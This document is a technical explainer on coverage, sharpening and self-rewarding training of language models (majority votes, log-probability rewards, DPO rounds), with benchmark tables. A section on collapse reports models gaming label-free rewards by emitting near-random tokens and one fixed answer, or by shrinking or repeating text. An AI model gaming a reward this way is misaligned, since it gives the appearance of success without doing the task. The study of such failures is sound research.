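Pass@N is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among N samples. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Some papers, including *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), call pass@N "coverage", which makes it easy to confuse with C_cov.

Pass@50 and the waiting time for the mode, the model's most likely response, can differ greatly because many responses can share one correct answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, but its correct solutions come in 10^20 equally likely wordings. Fifty samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, yet each individual solution has a probability of 3 × 10^(−21). If the wrong solutions vary as much, seeing the mode takes on the order of 10^20 draws. Conversely, a model that gives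 one wrong response 90% of the time and never gives the right answer has a waiting time of about 1.1 draws and a pass@50 of zero.

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) similarly describes pass@k (the same measure) as a test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere in the model's output distribution, not whether it is the most likely output. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that the measure ignores how probability is spread across responses, and C_cov depends on that spread.

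Guessing is a further problem for the true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks. Fifty random guesses all miss the right answer to a true-or-false question about once in 10^15 tries, and to a four-option question about once in two million. A score near 100% is therefore no evidence of ability on these tasks, and the two sets of maths problems are much more informative. Phi3-Medium's 83% on ProntoQA is worse than random guessing would achieve, so on some questions the model must be confidently wrong or fail to give a readable answer.

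### Does it help to accept near-modes?

Huang and colleagues themselves call this notion of coverage "somewhat stringent". Their looser standard, which an appendix defines, also accepts near-modes. For a chosen slack γ between 0 and 1, y is a near-mode if

π_base(y|x) ≥ (1 − γ) · π_base(y\*(x)|x).

A model is (ε, δ, γ)-sharpened if it meets the earlier definition with the near-modes' combined probability in place of the mode's. The matching coverage coefficient is

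C_cov,γ = average over prompts of 1/(combined base probability of the near-modes).

The main text of the preprint states the condition differently, requiring log π_base(y|x) to be at least 1 − γ times the highest log-probability. Taken literally, this excludes even the mode, because log-probabilities are negative. If the highest is −50 and γ is 0.1, the threshold is −45. The conference version drops this wording, and the proofs use the appendix definition.

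Counting near-modes greatly lowers the coverage coefficient when most of the variation is in wording. Suppose a solution has ten real decisions, in each of which the base model matches the mode with probability 0.75, and 20 places where it chooses between two interchangeable words at odds of 51 to 49. C_cov is about 12 million. At γ = 1/2, a response can differ from the mode in up to 17 of the interchangeable words and still count as a near-mode, but one different decision divides its probability by three and rules it out. C_cov,γ is therefore about 18, roughly the expected number of samples needed to get one that matches the mode in all ten decisions.

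The benefit fades as responses get longer. With 100 interchangeable words instead of 20, a typical response differs from the mode in 49 of them, which reduces its probability to about 14% of the mode's. The limit is still 17 differing words, and the base model stays within it only about once in 40 billion responses, even before counting the ten decisions. Setting γ to 0.9 would admit nearly all the variation in wording, but it would also admit some responses with a different decision, because it allows probabilities well below a third of the mode's.

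Near-modes make no difference in the opening example. If every token has a single alternative with probability 0.1, replacing one token divides the response's probability by nine, so at γ = 1/2 the only near-mode is the mode itself. A typical response differs from the mode in about 51 tokens and is about 10^49 times less probable. If the slack were wide enough to include typical responses, the base model would already count as sharpened.

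Huang and colleagues also prove their lower bound for γ = 1/2, so accepting near-modes doesn't improve the worst case. In the hard class, the favoured response is more than twice as probable as any other, so no other response is a near-mode. For reward-difference DPO, the tighter limit on the slack is only about 0.017 at γ_margin = 1/3, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, while replacing a single word that has probability 51% with one that has 49% already lowers the response's probability by 4%.

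### Coverage of final answers

When responses end in a short answer, we can ignore their wording. Let q(a|x) be the total base probability of all responses that end in answer a, and let a\*(x) be the most probable answer under q. The natural coverage coefficient is the average of 1/q(a\*(x)|x). It is at most 2 for true-or-false questions and at most 4 for questions with four options, provided that every response gives a valid answer. Huang and colleagues use q as a self-reward in their majority-voting experiments, but their sample bounds for specific algorithms use the log-probability of single responses. The calculations below go beyond their paper.

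Pass@N is useful evidence of coverage because the correct answer can't be more probable than the most probable answer, a\*. Drawing a\* therefore takes no more samples, on average, than drawing the correct answer. If the correct answer has a probability below 1 in 500, 50 samples miss it at least 90% of the time. Phi3-Medium's samples included a correct answer to 98.4% of the MATH questions, so apart from sampling error, the correct answer can be that improbable on at most about 2% of them. On the rest, a\* has a probability of at least 1 in 500. For Mistral-7B, the weakest model on this task, the correct answer could be that improbable on up to 20% of the questions.

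Training also has an easier target. With log q as the self-reward, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective has answer probabilities proportional to q raised to the power 1 + 1/β, and the mix of wordings for each answer stays the same. For one prompt, C_π for this target is at most 1/q(a\*). In the example with 10^20 wordings, this is about 3.3 if the correct answer is the most probable one, even though each individual solution is very rare.

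One drawback of this version of coverage is that its target may differ from the answer given by the most likely single response. If one derivation with probability 0.1 ends in 7, and 80 derivations with probability 0.01 apiece all end in 12, sharpening individual responses favours 7, while voting favours 12 because its total probability is 0.8.

The score is also no longer exact, because q is a sum over so many responses that the learner has to estimate it from samples. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, a vote needs about 800 samples to put the more likely one ahead 95% of the time. With exact scores, one sample of each would be enough. The existing bounds assume exact scores, so simply replacing the mode's probability with q(a\*) does not give a valid theorem.

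Nor does switching to answers remove DPO's dependence on C_conc, which comes from the other models in Π.

### What newer measurements add

A single pass@N figure gives little information about the hardest questions. If the correct answer had a probability of one in a million on 2% of questions, those questions would add 20,000 to the average number of draws needed to get the correct answer.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a more detailed measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with probability at least τ. One model might be right half the time on every question, while another is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. But the first model's Cover@τ falls from 100% at τ = 0.3 to zero at τ = 0.9, while the second model's is 50% at both thresholds.

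The proof for best-of-N fine-tuning sets aside prompts whose mode has probability below 1/K. Cover@τ would become an answer-level version of that cutoff, with τ = 1/K, if it used the most probable answer instead of the correct one. The method still couldn't distinguish very small probabilities without a very large number of samples.

Measurements also depend on how the samples are drawn. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) evaluates base models on mathematics and programming with 128 responses per question and reports pass@64. The standard estimate of pass@k is the chance that k responses, picked at random without replacement from the n sampled, include at least one correct response. One correct response out of 128 therefore gives a pass@64 of 50%, while none gives zero, so the result for a hard question can depend on whether a single sample happens to be correct.

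The same evaluation uses a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability at each step. If a correct solution needs a token outside that set, that solution will never be sampled, even though the base model gives it a positive probability. These settings are reasonable for testing what a deployed model can do, but with them the evaluation measures the coverage of an altered distribution. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* stops at k = 8 to limit computation, which reveals even less about rare answers.

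### How pre-training produces coverage

A base model gets its coverage from the text it learned to predict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how next-token training produces it. They write π_D for the distribution of the training data and π̂ for the trained model, and define the coverage profile

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) = the probability, over prompts and responses from the data, that π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

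Cov_N is the share of data responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a small value is good. For example, if Cov_100 is 0.05, the model gives 5% of data responses at most a hundredth of the probability they should have. Cov_N is related to C_cov. If π_D is replaced by a distribution that always gives the mode, Cov_N becomes the share of prompts on which the expected number of draws needed to get the mode is at least N.

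Chen and colleagues prove that when best-of-N sampling uses an external checker and on the order of N samples, its shortfall from the responses one wants to match is of the same order as the coverage profile for those responses.

Developers usually track a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which equals KL(π_D ‖ π̂) plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage, since

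Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂) / log(N/e).

But the KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens. At only 0.01 per token, a 512-token response has a KL divergence of about 5.1, and the inequality guarantees a Cov_N of at most 0.1 only when N is at least about 5 × 10^22.

This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with probability 1 in 10,000, and the training set has 1,000 examples. The rare response probably never appears, so the best-fitting model gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. Yet Cov_N is only 1 in 10,000, because the rare response is the only one the model fails to cover.

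The main theorem extends this to general model classes. It assumes that Π contains π_D and that training finds the model in Π with the highest likelihood on n examples. For N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − ρ, Cov_N is then at most of order

(1/log N) · min over α of [log 𝒩(α)/n + α] + [log 𝒩(c · log N) + log(1/ρ)]/n.

𝒩(α) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in Π to within α in the log-probability of every response, and c is a constant. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second term requires only a coarse approximation, which may take far fewer models. If Π is finite, the bound is at most of order log(|Π|/ρ)/n, regardless of response length.

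The proof compares a model's log-likelihood on the training responses with that of π_D. Each response to which the model gives only 1/N of the probability under π_D lowers its log-likelihood by log N relative to π_D, and the model can gain only a limited amount by chance on the other responses. A model with many such failures therefore has a lower likelihood than π_D. Since π_D is in Π, training would not produce that model.

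For models with a very large number of features, Chen and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that depends on the "inherent variance" of the data, which adds up how unpredictable each token's features are given the earlier tokens. This variance can grow with the length of the response, but it stays small if only a few tokens are hard to predict, as in the example with 12 uncertain tokens. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent may do worse than the theorem suggests. In one construction with a fixed step size, its coverage error grows in proportion to the response length. Normalising the gradients removes this dependence.

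Their experiments use a graph-reasoning task on which they can compute the data distribution. During training, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did. Across three response lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile did not. The same measurement is generally not possible for models trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows π_D(y|x).

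C_cov can be enormous even when the coverage profile is perfect. A model identical to π_D has a perfect profile, but if the data contain 10^20 equally likely wordings of a solution, the model gives each one a probability of at most 10^-20. A good profile can still ensure that the model sometimes reaches the correct final answer. Suppose 10% of data responses reach the correct answer, and only 1% of data responses are at least ten times less likely under the model than under π_D. The other correct responses make up at least 9% of the data, and the model gives them at least a tenth of that probability. Averaged over prompts, it therefore answers correctly at least 0.9% of the time, even if no single response has a probability near that.

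## When does self-ranking make answers better?

The sample bounds describe how many samples are needed to learn the base model's most probable response, the mode. They don't depend on whether the mode is correct, so showing that answers improve requires another step.

### From sharpening to accuracy

Let A be the share of prompts on which the mode is correct. If a trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened, the probability that a single random response from it is correct lies between

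A − ε − δ and A + ε + δ.

For the lower limit, sharpening fails on at most a fraction ε of prompts, so on at least a fraction A − ε the mode is correct and the model gives it with probability at least 1 − δ. The accuracy is therefore at least (A − ε)(1 − δ), which is no less than A − ε − δ. For the upper limit, where sharpening succeeds but the mode is wrong, the model gives a correct response with probability at most δ.

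Let S be the accuracy of ordinary sampling from the base model. For small ε and δ, sharpening raises accuracy only if A is above S, meaning the mode is right more often than a random response. For example, the mode might be right on 60% of prompts, where the base model answers correctly half the time, and wrong on the other 40%, where it answers correctly a fifth of the time. S is then 38%, and exact sharpening raises accuracy to 60%. Overall accuracy rises 30 points from the first group and falls 8 from the second. This loss matters to anyone who draws many samples and checks them, because the sharpened model never answers the second group correctly.

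### A correct answer split between two responses

A can be below S even when the base model favours the correct answer. For example, the four responses could have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The second and third are different derivations of the correct answer, while the first and fourth end in two different wrong answers.

| | Base model | Sharpening responses (β = 0.5) | Sharpening answers (β = 0.5) |
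|---|---|---|---|
| First response (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Second and third (correct) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

When the self-reward is the log-probability of a single response, training works exactly as the theorems guarantee, yet accuracy falls from 50% to 35%, or to about 4% at β = 0.1. More samples don't help, because they only bring the model closer to this less accurate target. Ranking by agreement picks the correct answer because it adds the probabilities of the two derivations that reach it.

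The result reverses if the first response is correct and the second and third share a wrong answer. Agreement then lowers accuracy from 40% to 34%, while log-probability raises it to 64%. Which score is better depends on how a real model's mistakes are spread, and finding that out takes experiments.

### Is the most probable response usually right?

Huang and colleagues first tested the log-probability score without any training. For each question, they took the 50 responses from the repeated-sampling experiments, kept the most probable one and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding. They added Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, to the maths, logic and science tasks described earlier. For this game, they used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to play it.

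On every combination of model and task, the most probable of the 50 responses beat a random one. This is fairly direct evidence that A is above S, although the most probable of 50 may be far less probable than the true mode. Greedy decoding was harder to beat, because it already favours probable tokens. Picking the most probable of the 50 beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, and on at least one task for every model, but it did worse on some combinations.

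Huang and colleagues also report that correct responses tend to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. But the comparison pools responses to different questions, and easy questions could produce both higher probabilities and more correct answers. The pattern could therefore appear even if log-probability were useless for ranking two responses to the same question.

In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Llama 3.2 3B was too inaccurate on some tasks for its probabilities to be a good guide. GPT-3.5 had the bias towards short answers mentioned at the start. A 20-token guess whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a log-probability of about −4.5, while a 200-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.97 has a log-probability of about −6.1. The guess therefore ranks higher, even though each token of the solution is more probable. Dividing by length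 reverses the order. In these tests, length-normalised scores and majority votes generally gave larger gains than the raw log-probability.

For four promising combinations, Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the most probable of 50 responses to each prompt.

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.24% | 2.41 |
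| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.82% | 0.64 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA | 12.46% | 1.08 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.88% | 5.55 |

The gains are relative, so a 19.24% gain over a greedy accuracy of 40% would be just under 8 percentage points. Huang and colleagues compared random samples from the trained model with greedy decoding from the original, which makes gains harder to show. But they also chose combinations in which best-of-N selection had already worked well, and they report the best checkpoint of each run, averaged over three runs. Both of these choices favor the method. Mistral-7B got much worse at first and spent about 90% of its training steps recovering, which they attribute to poor tuning.

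All four runs trained on selected responses, not on pairs. They support the theory of best-of-N fine-tuning and leave the theorems about DPO untested.

### Can the model tell its good answers from its bad ones?

Self-ranking improves answers only if the answers the model scores highly are correct more often than the rest. Song and colleagues measured this gap in *Mind the Gap*, and their results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K show how much it depends on the way the model is asked to judge. The figures are relative gaps in percent, which rescale the accuracy gained by keeping only the high-scoring answers.

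| Model size (parameters) | Multiple-choice verdict | Reasoning, then right or wrong | Reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

A multiple-choice verdict works best for the 7-billion model and does real harm for the one twice its size. The two methods that let the model reason first are less erratic, with a positive gap at every size above the smallest. For the 7-billion model, combining all three raises the gap to 9.12. Nobody could have predicted the −6.09 from model size, so it seems wise to measure the gap on a few hundred questions with known answers before training on a model's verdicts. (That brings in outside information again, though not much of it.)

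### Training on pairs the model judged

The best-known results for self-ranked pairs come from models that grade their own responses. Yuan and colleagues' Llama 2 70B model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard after three rounds of the procedure described earlier. It also became better at judging responses.

*AlpacaEval* uses a language model to compare a system's responses to general instructions with those of a reference system. A higher win rate means the judge prefers the system's responses more often, but they may not be correct.

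*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge as well. The model grades its own judgements, and these grades are used to form preference pairs that train it to judge. The first two of four DPO rounds use pairs of responses and pairs of judgements, and the last two use only pairs of responses. AlpacaEval win rates for this method and for a self-rewarding baseline with length control were as follows.

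| Round | Self-rewarding baseline | With training of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The baseline had almost stopped improving by round four. That fits the idea that a fixed ability to judge limits the gains from more rounds, but one run of four rounds can't establish it. Both methods started from a model fine-tuned on human rankings.

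Self-rewarding methods are weak in mathematics, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses.

### Training on pairs the model voted on

For problems with short answers, voting among a model's sampled answers has worked better than having the model judge them. Prasad and colleagues applied their method to the base version of Llama 3 8B, with β = 0.5, and compared it with three other ways of using the model's samples. The figures are accuracies in percent with greedy decoding, except in the second row.

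| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Before training, majority of eight samples | 51.8 | 18.2 |
| Two rounds of fine-tuning on majority-answer solutions | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Two rounds on pairs ranked by a separate reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| One round on pairs ranked by votes | 61.0 | 17.4 |
| Two rounds on pairs ranked by votes | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Two rounds on pairs ranked by the answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 |

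The model trained without an answer key ended less than a point behind the one trained with it. Training on pairs also beat plain fine-tuning on majority answers, by 7.2 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH. This is the closest comparison here between pairs and selected responses, and it favors pairs, contrary to the worst-case bounds. But the comparison isn't clean, because the pair loss also gives more weight to clear votes and includes a fine-tuning term on the winning response. Liu and colleagues recommend the same kind of term to protect DPO from responses that no pair contains. Removing the weights alone lowered scores by 1 to 2.5 points.

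On GSM8K, the trained model's single answers were 12 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Sharpening a model exactly towards its most common answer to each problem can't make it more accurate than always giving that answer. The vote only estimates the most common answer from eight samples, and a base model may also improve by learning to finish its solutions in the expected format. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that training on some problems improved the answers to others.

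The second round improved single answers but not votes. The accuracy of an eight-sample vote from the trained model fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. The model's answers were becoming more consistent, so voting improved accuracy less. A third round brought little further improvement.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the share of votes that the top answer needed before a problem could enter the training set. The table gives the results of one round on MATH. "Difference in accuracy" is how much more often the winners were correct than the losers.

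| Votes required | Pairs | Difference in accuracy | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

The first threshold removes nothing, because a single vote out of eight already exceeds it. Raising it to 50% improves the result even though it discards almost three quarters of the pairs, but raising it to 70% leaves too few. The sample bounds cover the effect of having fewer pairs but not the effect of ranking them more accurately, since every ranking counts as correct in them by definition.

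On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, two rounds of training raised the share that Llama 3 8B Instruct solved from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 70B model's 17.2%. Roughly three quarters of the gain came from easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, the 8B model rose from 0.4% to 2.5%, still below the 70B model's 3.6%. The training data included the test puzzles but not their solutions.

### Early gains, then collapse

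Preference training usually stops after two to four rounds. Reinforcement learning with the same voting score can run for hundreds of steps, with new votes at every step, and the serious failures occur in these longer runs.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. Each step used 16 problems with 32 responses each, and a response earned a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions, accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at roughly double the original model's, about the same level as with correct labels. When they came from DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. Longer training on MATH eventually led to the same fall.

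When the model collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Its responses had become nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. Actual training had produced the fixed-sentence model that satisfied the success criterion of *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example in which the model reasons correctly and then writes "0" as its final answer.

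Sharpening alone can't explain this collapse. He et al. prove that training on majority votes converges to the initial majority answer, provided the majority never changes, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. Both papers connect collapse to prompts where the initial majority answer is wrong. But a model that converged to its initial majority answer on every prompt would still be right on the share A of prompts where that answer is correct. *Co-rewarding* reports accuracy near zero after majority-vote training, far below any plausible A. Accuracy can fall that low only if the majority changes from a right answer to a wrong one on many prompts, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen.

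Different scores fail in different ways. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five label-free rewards, each tuned separately:

- The probability of the whole response rewarded brevity, and responses shrank until they were too short to be useful.
- Average log-probability per token and average next-token entropy rewarded repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

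Dividing by length, the usual fix for overly short answers, fails in its own way if a model trains against it for long enough. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting He and colleagues tried, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

The starting model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable under prolonged training with majority votes, and only on maths problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

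Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. They could stop training near the peak by holding out 1% of the problems, with their answers, as a validation set. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO postponed the collapse considerably, and the share of votes for the top answer identified those problems about as well as an answer key did. Taking all the votes from the original model before training began kept training stable at a similar accuracy, because a model can't raise its reward by agreeing with itself more often when the labels are fixed.

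### Why wrong votes can still help

In a small experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. Over 25 problems, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already had, which is plain sharpening. They then chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. Training on any one of these made the model more confident in its mistakes but also corrected its answers to two unseen problems.

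Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain such effects by looking at whole batches. Each training step adds up the gradients from many prompts, where a gradient is the change in the weights computed from one prompt. In their measurements, with batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, so a wrong vote hardly affects its own prompt. The effect of wrong votes depends instead on how their gradients add up. The sum of 64 equal-sized errors is only 8 times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions, but 64 times as large if they all point the same way.

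To test this, they computed the update that different rewards would produce from the same responses and estimated its cosine with the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Cosine |
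|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels with flips chosen by response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels with flips chosen by response length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.42 |

The same number of errors can be harmless or very damaging, depending on whether they follow a common rule. The value for majority votes was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested. The value for confidence scores was lower because they favour the same kind of response on every prompt.

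Wilson and colleagues didn't test the log-probability of a whole response, which is the score used in most of the theory. That score is biased towards short responses on all prompts, so its errors would probably not cancel. But they might not hurt at first. Rewarding length pointed away from the correct update in this setting, so rewarding brevity would initially have pointed partly towards it.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on its own votes corrected some of its wrong majority answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 training steps on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. On these 13 problems, the model moved away from its original majority answer, so the improvement is not sharpening in the strict sense. Training on correct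 labels still produced larger gains on the full set of 500 problems.

| | Trained on votes | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 samples | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Training on the model's own votes produced 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. The model mostly learned to give its most common answer more consistently.

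The training runs cover one model and 20 steps, well short of the point where other studies saw collapse. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than they would if they were unrelated. Qwen models are also known to improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness.

Studies also partly disagree about whether votes should come from the original model or be collected afresh from the current one. Wilson and colleagues find that the original model's votes are nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provide much less of the correct update as training goes on. Shafayat and colleagues found the original model's votes safer and about as good. They can both be right if fresh votes are more useful early in training and more dangerous late. Prasad and colleagues use an intermediate approach, preference training in rounds, where the votes stay fixed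 within a round and new ones are taken from the updated model for the next.
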